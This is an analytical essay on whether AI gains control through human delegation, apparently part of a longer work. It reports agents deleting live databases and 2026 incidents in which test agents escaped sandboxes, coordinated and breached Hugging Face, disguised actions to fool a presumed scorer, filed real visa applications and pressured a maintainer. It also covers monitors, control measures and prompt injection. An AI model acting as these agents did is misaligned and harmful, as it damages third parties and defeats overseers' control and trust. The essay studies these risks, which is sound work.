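An agent's credentials and connections determine what it can reach, while permission prompts limit what it can do without approval. If the laptop it runs on holds a key to the live database, a prompt may be the only safeguard for the data. A safer arrangement is a *sandbox*, a closed-off area where the agent can work freely but can't reach anything important. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. Turning off the prompts is dangerous but takes only one setting.

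### How often people let agents act without asking

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off. It also reports that 62 per cent of users had at some point either turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" on Bash, the program through which an agent can run almost any command. The quarter of sessions is a better guide to everyday use, because the 62 per cent includes people who did so only once. An earlier Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience.

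People who keep approval prompts on don't necessarily read them. Users approve 97 per cent of requests, according to the developer website Hyrax, which would be reasonable if nearly all the requests were harmless. But when Anthropic tested people with dangerous commands, they blocked only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Yet users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. People seem to read the plan but click through the individual steps, which suggests that a company would do better to ask for approval rarely and only about things that matter.

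Anthropic's answer is "auto mode", which uses a second AI program, a classifier, to block dangerous commands. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, and did not get worse as sessions went on. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and small teams, though large business customers still have to turn it on. The company has an interest in showing that its product is safer than its customers' judgement, but the gap between the two is so wide that some of it is probably real. Still, the classifier missed about one dangerous command in nine, and its users are relying on one AI program to supervise another.

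Agents are spreading quickly among programmers. Anthropic's economic researchers report that the share of projects showing signs of agent activity on GitHub, the main website for storing code, has more than doubled since late 2025. They also found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. But the earlier study found that agents were rare outside software. None of these figures measures how many companies let an agent change a live system, and an agent that only drafts code for someone to review can't do that. The figures therefore don't show that businesses in general have handed their operations to AI.

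### What the agents deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software companies, was trying out an agent made by Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without his approval. It deleted his live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent could reach the live data while working in development, and the freeze evidently depended on the agent following it. A separate test database would have protected the records even if the agent ignored his instructions.

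The agent then told Lemkin that rolling back the database would not restore the data. He tried it anyway and recovered the data. The agent also wrote a widely quoted confession saying that it had panicked. A language model can write a plausible confession without reliable information about why it acted, so the confession is poor evidence about the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its recovery tools and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

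The second case is in dispute. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to much of the internet, had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four unnamed people said engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a service. Kiro chose to delete the service's environment and rebuild it. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that nobody had required a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

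Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It said that the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one region, and that no customer had asked about it. According to Amazon, Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times also reported that another Amazon agent had contributed to a second incident, but Amazon says that no second event affected AWS.

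The two accounts of the December interruption are mostly compatible. A person had too much access, the agent shared it, and the agent chose a drastic repair. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the interruption. But Kiro reportedly chose to delete the environment, whereas an ordinary tool would have done so only when someone told it to. The permissions were dangerous partly because of what the agent might do with them, so blaming them doesn't clear the agent. Amazon afterwards required a second person's review for access to live systems. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a motive to play down the agent's part, and the newspaper's sources may also have had motives of their own.

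The third case is better documented because the owner, Alexey Grigorev, published a detailed account of his own mistakes, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. Grigorev runs free online courses in data engineering. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS.

Grigorev used Terraform, a program that builds and removes rented computers and databases from a written description. Terraform records what it has built in a *state file*. Grigorev had left that file on his old laptop, so Terraform on the new one treated everything as missing and began to rebuild it. He noticed and stopped it. He asked Claude to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the old files across. Claude unpacked them, which replaced the new state file with the old one, and then ran Terraform's command to destroy everything listed in it, including the live course platform with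 two and a half years of homework and projects.

Grigorev had let Claude run Terraform's commands, including the destructive one. He had not turned on AWS's deletion protection, and his automatic backups disappeared with the database. AWS staff found a copy he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including 1,943,200 rows in one table. The accident began with a small setup mistake on the new laptop (Fortune, 2026), but Grigorev puts more weight on having delegated commands he used to review, which he says "removed the last safety layer", and he now runs those commands himself.

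He had put both websites under one Terraform setup to save 5 to 10 dollars a month, although Claude had advised him to keep them apart. Following that advice would have protected him from what Claude did later. Afterwards he paid about 10 per cent more for AWS because he needed faster support.

In April 2026 an access token led to a similar accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database with a single request to its cloud provider, Railway. The agent had found the token on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens with narrower access. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the rental firms lost reservations and that some could not find records for customers arriving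 to collect their cars.

Railway's website already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but deletion requests sent directly by a program took effect immediately. Railway says in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that it recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs. The delay is a better failsafe than another approval prompt because it works even if the user clicks without reading. Unlike an instruction to be careful, it also protects against an agent that is confidently wrong.

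In both Grigorev's case and PocketOS's, the backups the customer could see seemed to have been deleted with the database, but the provider still had a copy. This was partly luck, since Grigorev did not know the copy existed. A backup is best protected by storing it where the agent's credentials do not work.

### The case that people will hand over the keys

These people could have restricted their agents more tightly but chose not to. The writer Duncan Sabien thinks control will generally pass to AI this way. His essay *Takeover Not Required* (2025) argues that a powerful AI won't need to seize vital systems because people will give it control of them "willingly and enthusiastically". He wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

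Sabien argues that competition will push companies to delegate more to AI. A company that gives an AI more freedom gets work done faster, its competitors follow, and what was once an impressive saving becomes normal. The most capable system will be useful for the most tasks, so people will connect it to the most things. If some future system is capable enough to threaten humanity, Sabien reasons, it will probably already run much of the economy. He also argues that people will find it hard to take back control, since by then they will depend on the system.

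This could happen without any single reckless decision, and it fits what programmers do with approval prompts. It assumes that developers release their most capable systems, but a developer might keep one for its own research. A commenter on the forum post *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023) raises the more basic objection that AI cannot get as far as killing everyone if people keep control of the dangerous equipment. This is close to the authority argument. Sabien would answer that people are able to keep control, but that doing so puts them at a disadvantage and they will lose to those who don't.

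### Two trading firms

Sabien illustrates the cost of human review with two investment firms that use equally good AI to choose trades. One has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it, and the other simply follows the AI. He says that once the AI reliably outperforms human traders, the second firm will make far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

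Whether he is right depends on how often the AI makes a costly mistake. Suppose that an ordinary trade earns 100 dollars and a bad mistake costs 50,000. The checking firm makes 100 trades a day, pays its team 2,000 dollars a day and catches nine mistakes in ten. The other firm makes 1,000 trades a day and catches none. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are bad mistakes, the average daily profits in dollars are roughly:

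Checks everything: 100 × 100 − 2,000 − (100 × *p* × 0.1 × 50,000) = 8,000 − 500,000*p*

Checks nothing: 1,000 × 100 − (1,000 × *p* × 50,000) = 100,000 − 50,000,000*p*

The two are equal when:

*p* = 92,000 ÷ 49,500,000 ≈ 0.0019, or about one mistake in 540 trades

Checking is more profitable if mistakes are more common than that. But a firm that checks nothing doesn't start losing money until mistakes reach one in 500, so it stays ahead until its profit is almost gone. With these numbers, the careless firm would take a long time to fall behind.

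Sabien's example leaves out a third kind of firm, which checks its trades with a simple program. Suppose that the program rejects any order above a set size, costs almost nothing, causes no delay and catches only half the mistakes. The average daily profits would then be:

| Bad mistakes | Team checks everything | Nobody checks | Program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 trades | 7,950 | 95,000 | 97,500 |
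| 1 in 1,000 | 7,500 | 50,000 | 75,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 7,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 5,500 | −150,000 | −25,000 |

The program beats having no check at every error rate, and the human team wins only when mistakes are very common. So slow checks are a much bigger competitive disadvantage than checks in general. The program helps against crude errors, such as an absurdly large order, but does little against the danger Sabien has most in mind, which is a long, complicated plan that nobody understands and in which every step looks acceptable.

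The team's figures are also generous. If its members caught only 13.6 per cent of mistakes, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, their firm could not both make a profit and beat the firm that checks nothing, at any error rate. A company that pays for human approval doesn't benefit from it if the reviewers just click "yes".

Averages hide one more thing, which is the chance of ruin. Suppose that one recommendation in a million would bankrupt the firm. Over 250 trading days, the firm that checks nothing makes 250,000 trades, so its chance of going bankrupt within the year is:

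1 − (1 − 0.000001)²⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22 per cent

The checking firm's chance would be about 0.25 per cent. But in most years nothing would happen, so the careless firm's investors would see only its larger profits.

This has happened without AI. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on its servers but missed one, and an obsolete program there began sending unintended orders. Knight lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes, and other investors had to rescue it. An American rule already required brokers to have automatic controls that stop such orders, and the regulator later fined Knight 12 million dollars for breaking it. So if Sabien's second firm traded directly on an American exchange, the law would not let it simply follow its AI and would require it to operate something like the third firm.

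### Liability, insurance and experience

The usual reply to Sabien is that companies face pressures other than competition, and Knight's fine is one example. Liability makes companies pay for harm to others. Insurers can demand precautions before selling them a policy, and regulators can require precautions too. Companies also learn from failures that lose them money.

The trading example shows why liability matters. If the firms paid only a tenth of the cost of each mistake and other people bore the rest, the checking firm would not overtake its rival until there was one bad mistake in about 54 trades, rather than one in 540. Courts have shown some willingness to make firms pay for their software's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misled about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot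 was responsible for its own actions.

Liability can't take more from a company than it has. A firm worth a billion dollars stands to lose the same amount whether it causes a billion dollars of damage or a trillion. The threat of a lawsuit therefore works best against moderate harm and gives companies little extra reason to prevent global harm. Insurance has a similar problem, because insurers rely on most of their customers not having an accident at the same time.

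There is good evidence that failures lead to checks, at least when the failures are small. Replit separated its databases, Railway added a delay, and Grigorev stopped letting the agent run destructive commands. Amazon went further in March 2026 after a run of outages on its shopping website, one of which blocked checkout for six hours. An internal briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to changes made with AI. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer to approve such changes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools and that the cause was not faulty code written by AI, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*.

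In all these cases, companies added checks after something had gone wrong. As with Pinker's accident statistics, that works only if people survive the first accident. Amazon's new rule may also be hard to keep up. If agents produce more changes and the number of senior engineers stays the same, each engineer will have less time for each approval, and Anthropic's test suggests that approvals will become less reliable as a result.

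The evidence supports the first part of Sabien's argument more than the second. People give agents more authority because it saves trouble, often without the failsafes assumed in step 4. But the systems in these cases were not vital, and their owners took the authority back within days.

### The cost of switching off

Sabien expects switching AI off to get harder as it becomes more useful. He imagines a hospital that saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it. Once people are used to the higher figure, removing the AI looks like letting 100 patients die every week rather than returning to normal. With each improvement, switching the AI off would give up more, while experts still disagree about whether the danger is real.

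Sabien also gives the example of Thomas Edison's death in 1931, when the American government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes in his memory. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and President Hoover asked people to dim their lights for one minute instead. Electric lighting had been a novelty fifty years before. Sabien concludes that "we can just shut it down" is technically true of AI but useless in practice, particularly because a shutdown would need rival governments to agree.

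A tribute to an inventor is weak evidence of what a government would do in an emergency. After the attacks of September 2001, American authorities grounded all civilian flights within hours. This was enormously expensive, but almost nobody objected, because everyone had seen the attacks. Sabien's point applies best to dangers that some people can still deny.

The disruption caused by switching off an AI also depends on what can replace it. Google kept ordinary automation ready to take over the cooling of its data centres, so switching off the AI there would waste electricity but would not stop the servers. A hospital could likewise go back to its old methods if it had kept enough staff who could work without AI, but not if it had dismissed them. When companies decide which alternatives to stop maintaining, they therefore also decide how disruptive switching off the AI will be, though they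 will usually see this as a decision about saving money.

### One faulty file

All these agents worked for one company at a time. A program that was not AI but had wide permissions helps show what such permissions can do.

CrowdStrike is an American company whose security software watches for intruders on computers in airlines, banks, hospitals and government offices. The software needs deep access to these computers, and it frequently receives small files that describe new threats. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file. The software supplied 20 pieces of information, but the file made it look for a twenty-first, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's testing program had passed the file because of a bug.

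The company withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, about 8.5 million machines had crashed, which was less than one per cent of the computers running Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some American emergency telephone lines stopped working. Withdrawing the file did not repair a machine that could no longer start, and in many cases somebody had to go to the computer and delete the file by hand. If each repair had taken a technician a quarter of an hour, the total would have been:

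8,500,000 × 0.25 hours ≈ 2.1 million hours, or roughly 1,000 people working for a year

Most systems were running again within days of the CrowdStrike outage. It caused billions of dollars of damage but did not come close to setting civilisation back. CrowdStrike's file only crashed the machines, and recovery would have been much harder if it had erased their data.

Those airlines had bought a security product and let CrowdStrike update it, and none would have said that it had put CrowdStrike in charge of its flights. But the right to update software on a computer is close to the right to control it, and a supplier with this right at thousands of organisations has power over infrastructure that no single customer granted. An AI agent with permission to write and send out updates at a company like CrowdStrike would have that power, even if its job description mentioned only software maintenance.

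CrowdStrike sent the file to every customer at once, without the ordinary failsafe of trying it on a small number of machines first. It has since introduced staged releases. Delta Air Lines sued, saying the outage had cost it about 500 million dollars, while CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract capped the company's liability at under 10 million. Few customers left, which only partly supports what Sabien says about dependence. Replacing such a product takes a lot of work, but many customers may also have thought it still worth having.

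### Many copies of one model

AI agents could cause a global accident even if each has permission to change only its own company's systems. Thousands of companies run agents on the same few models. If those models share a weakness, the same trigger could make many agents fail together.

Suppose that 1,000 companies each run an agent, and that each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of deleting its company's database on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one company a day loses its data, and the others carry on. If instead all the agents respond to the same trigger, and it appears on one day in 1,000, nothing happens for years and then all 1,000 companies lose their data at once. The average is the same:

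1,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000) = 1 company a day

But the second pattern, which looks safe until it fails, does far more harm because the companies cannot help one another and all need the same specialists.

The trigger might be a new version of the model that behaves differently in some rare situation, or a change in a popular program that many agents misread in the same way. An attacker might also hide instructions in a web page or a piece of shared code that he expects agents to read. He could then make many companies' agents act against their owners without breaking into any of those companies directly.

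Agents would probably fail less uniformly than CrowdStrike's software did. A faulty file causes the same crash on every machine that reads it, while agents have different tasks, instructions and permissions, and a model often gives different answers to the same question. That variation offers some protection, though a new version of a model that made a dangerous answer slightly more likely would still affect many users. Nobody has yet reported a mass failure of this kind, and the deletions at Replit, PocketOS and Grigorev's website were separate accidents months apart.

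Developers could lower the risk by releasing new versions in stages, as CrowdStrike now does, and companies could use different models to do the work and to check it. Providers would also need the capacity to help many customers at once. AWS took a day to restore one database for a customer who had paid extra for faster support. He might have waited much longer if 100,000 customers had lost their databases the same night.

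## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents exceeded their permissions

The agents that deleted databases used passwords and permissions that people had given them. In July 2026, however, agents that OpenAI was testing gained access without permission by breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to step 2 of the authority argument, an AI can command enough to do global harm only if people give it control of vital systems. The attack fell far short of global harm, but it shows that an AI can gain some control that people meant to withhold.

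On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. METR, which measures what AI models can do, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and transcripts.

### The test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task specifies a software flaw that the agent must use to break into a practice machine and retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do.

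Each agent could run programs and install software packages inside its own sandbox. OpenAI intended each agent to have no access to the internet or the other agents, and allowed it to exploit only the specified flaw. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate, and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with more safeguards.

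Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of them, or 22 per cent, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. Compared with the other 700 tasks, an unsolved one was this much more likely to come up:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times

OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to probe their sandboxes. It had given some of them far more reasoning time than its customers can buy.

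### Two months of warnings

The trouble had begun in May, during training. An agent that needed a missing file left a note in the shared service from which agents fetched software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and a team inside OpenAI saw signs of it.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the package service, which stopped working. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The investigators rebuilt the service, blocked the routes they had found and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how much the agents were communicating,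 or why it mattered.

Agents regained internet access at 12:06 a.m. on 8 July by exploiting flaws in the rebuilt package service, including at least one that was previously unknown. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) fairly emphasizes the signs that OpenAI missed. The company did respond to a warning in early July, but its repair held for only about two days.

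### From a message board to Hugging Face

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents that week. Late on 8 July, one that was stuck on an impossible task worked out how to leave messages where the others would find them. Over the next five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some of the agents assigned work to the rest.

Within hours the agents had found a way to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by the wrong method, so they spent days trying to get round this check. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. METR learned what the agents had concluded from the reasoning that the models write out as they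 work, which may not fully explain their actions.

The agents targeted Hugging Face because they reasoned that its private data might reveal how the scorer worked. METR had AI classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. On 10 July one agent found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed in a public dataset and shared them. Early the next day the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets, and that afternoon another ran its own commands on them. About 700 agents took part, including over 90 per cent of the 533 that had already been using the message board for some hours.

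The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took complete control of at least one machine. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access in several clusters of computers. They also collected keys to the company's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system, and copied four private collections of source code.

Many of the agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the activity malicious and did not take part. A third had a key that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and did not use it, but continued with the rest of the attack. METR searched all its transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none did. Any restraint OpenAI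 had trained into these models worked too rarely to count as a safeguard.

### What ended the attack

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process shut them down but doesn't know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI still had not noticed when Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Hugging Face did not know who was behind it, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says that Hugging Face had reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, agents in later tests broke deep into OpenAI's own research systems, which set off an alert. Investigators connected the two cases on 20 July, twelve days after the agents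 had got onto the internet and nine days after they entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI stopped the tests, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

Nobody has reported that the agents destroyed anything at Hugging Face, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The damage was the theft of code and some private data, plus the work of replacing Hugging Face's keys and reconstructing what had happened. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events.

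The attack ended partly because of an unexplained shutdown and partly because the victim was watching. OpenAI could not have relied on either. The company says that the monitoring it has since added, in which AI examines the agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about their plans, but later models might not. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR examined, agents had already disguised some of their actions, although these were small trials meant to fool the scorer.

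METR acknowledges limits to its evidence. OpenAI set the dates and could remove confidential details. The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying but isn't confident that it would have.

### The other incidents

Other developers and testers soon found incidents of their own.

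| Test | What the agents did | Reported harm | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking tests, from April | Gained unauthorised access to three organisations | Malicious software ran on 15 systems | Anthropic found the cases in a later review |
| Anthropic's form-filling test, May and August | Filed 20 visa applications on a live government website | None; officials processed no application | Anthropic reported it to the government |
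| AISI's hacking tests, 25–28 July | Took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | None found | AISI noticed unusual network traffic |

Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations* reports that a review by Anthropic found Claude had gained unauthorised access to three companies. According to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests had faulty settings, and the model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The faulty tests went back to April, but Anthropic did not disclose the breaches until the end of July. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar asked who had been responsible for reviewing the network logs and complained that an earlier reply had not answered the question.

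The letter included the same questions about Irregular, an outside company involved in the testing. Cases involving Meta and Google also arose during its tests. When several developers use the same tester, a mistake in its set-up can affect all of them.

Some of the year's cases involved American government websites, including a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one at the State Department. Anthropic had given a model a practice copy of a government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and, without any hacking, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications.

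In the British case, AISI was testing seven models on two hacking challenges. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions came from Mythos 5 and the other two from GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that AISI contained the incident within about an hour of detecting it on 28 July, but the activity had started on 25 July.

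Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but this is not an estimate of how often AI products misbehave. The *Incident Report* explains that AISI tests models under "deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters off. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had also not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

### Careless testing or capable agents

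These incidents can be read as deployment errors. People set up the tests badly, left the internet connected, switched off the protective filters and ignored alarms. Anyone who accepts the authority argument can say that people gave the agents far too much access and can stop doing so. The incidents can also be read as a result of agents becoming more capable. People have always set up computer systems badly, but an exposed password or a misconfigured server often does no harm because nobody finds it or knows what to do with it. On this reading, the errors were normal, and the change in 2026 was that agents had become capable enough to turn them into intrusions.

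The details of the British and Anthropic cases mostly support the first reading. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, and a model needs no unusual skill to fill in a live form. OpenAI also made plain mistakes in the Hugging Face case. It had given many agents the same credentials, and it restarted the hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over the package service.

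OpenAI's later experiments also support this reading. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in OpenAI's products. However, a hundredfold reduction may not be enough with so many agents. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, seven out of 700 would have remained, and a single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

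Other facts about the attack fit the second reading better. OpenAI had tried to block internet access, and the agents got through by finding flaws that the software's maker had not known about. A less capable agent would probably have stayed in the sandbox. OpenAI now warns that a group of agents may find and abuse a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect environment.

The most direct test comes from AISI, which reported a further experiment in September. It ran models in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, and counted how often they carried out a *supply-chain attack* that nobody had asked for. Such an attack tampers with software that other people will install. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one against targets outside its task in 6.3 per cent of runs. For an early version of its successor, GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 29.2 per cent:

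29.2 ÷ 6.3 ≈ 4.6 times as often

The second reading predicts this result if the conditions were otherwise the same. But the figures don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol tried less often or tried nearly as often and failed. The simulation also lacked the filters that apply to customers.

A simple sum shows how the two readings fit together. Suppose that a developer runs 1,000 tests and sets up 1 per cent of them wrongly, so that in ten of them an agent could reach something real. If agents took the opportunity as often as they did in AISI's simulation, the expected number of intrusions would be:

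GPT-5.6 Sol: 10 × 0.063 ≈ 0.6

GPT-6 Astra: 10 × 0.292 ≈ 2.9

The developer would have to cut its errors from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent to return to the earlier number with the newer model. So careful deployment works, but the same degree of care provides less safety as models improve.

A model as capable as the research model, but trained differently, might not have attacked Hugging Face. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it for persistence, and the training had sometimes rewarded it for breaking rules. In one exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, using a page that offered no way to set it. The agent explored its surroundings, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI says the model earned a reward in exercises like this one, and that such probing became more common as training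 went on.

People contributed to the attack by giving the agents a hacking task, a great deal of computing time and no filters, which counts as "cooperation" in the wide sense. But nobody put the agents in charge of Hugging Face, whose safety depended on how well another company ran a test that Hugging Face didn't control. The attack undermines the main reason for believing step 2, which is that an AI can reach only what people give it access to. It doesn't disprove step 2, because 41 servers are far too few to cause global harm.

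### How far short of global harm

No investigation has shown an agent seeking lasting power. The agents at OpenAI did collect keys and administrator accounts, as an AI that wanted power would, but the reasoning METR examined was overwhelmingly about passing the test. Some agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help other agents. They seem to differ from the machine Russell describes, which resists being switched off so that it can finish its task. But most of these agents had already given up on their own task, so they had little reason to keep running.

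METR's inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Similar access could also have led to more damage. Other companies download software and models from Hugging Face, and the agents altered one of its private code collections and proposed a change to it. The change never reached users. If it had, the harm could have spread as CrowdStrike's faulty file did, through a supplier that its customers trusted.

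The agents also joined in worryingly fast, with hundreds of copies of a model taking up the same bad idea within hours. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. The description is reasonable, but the claim that it might be the last is a forecast, and developers have so far kept finding and disclosing incidents.

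### Pauses and a new definition

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It also promised stronger sandboxes, tighter network controls and round-the-clock monitoring. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

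On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters reported at the end of the month, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests.

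These expensive decisions are evidence for step 4, since developers who saw a danger held back. But they held back only after an intrusion, and the September escape happened even though people who knew exactly what they were guarding against had spent weeks on repairs.

ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that OpenAI has since disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms, and one in which an agent published a secret key in pieces to get it past security controls. California's attorney general has subpoenaed the company. Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, citing the recent incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

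On 16 October the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA gave such events an official name, "control incident". Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines this as an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. ("Super intelligence" is the term President Trump has ordered the government to use for AI in general.) A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directs, so it would leave out most of what Claude did at the Monterrey water utility.

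The document's ten practices include least privilege, a short list of permitted network addresses, ways to stop agents quickly, and checks on every safeguard before a restart. The agencies also tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They have thus adopted the second reading as a design rule, though most of their remedies follow from the first.

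All ten practices are voluntary. According to Hoefer, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House said that developers must report incidents immediately and assigned an official to design a reporting process. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to California officials, the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face noticed it. A developer that finds a smaller incident in its own logs may still have no legal duty to tell anyone.

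## Biological weapons: help that needs no control of infrastructure

Unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a chatbot can only answer questions, but its answers might help somebody start a pandemic. That could do global harm without involving a power station, a bank or a missile. Yet according to the authority argument, a chatbot should be one of the safest kinds of AI, because nobody has put it in charge of anything.

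Unlike the other dangers, a contagious pathogen makes its own copies, and people carry them across borders without knowing it. An attacker who wants to black out a continent, by contrast, has to reach every power plant or find a flaw that many of them share. The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. A disease that spread as easily as Covid-19 and killed a larger share of those it infected could plausibly set civilisation back even if it could not kill everyone, a question RAND's researchers left open.

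So far this danger has only been predicted. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* points out that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself, obtaining materials for one or releasing a pathogen.

### From intent to release

A biological attack requires someone who wants to carry it out, knowledge of how to do it, materials, successful laboratory work and a way to release the agent.

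| Step | Where AI could help | What people and physical limits still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Very little | Few people want to cause mass death. |
| Knowledge | A great deal, by explaining research and answering follow-up questions | The user has to recognise wrong answers. |
| Materials | Somewhat, with planning | Suppliers can refuse an order or report it. |
| Laboratory work | Somewhat, by suggesting why an experiment failed | The work takes equipment, time and practised hands. |
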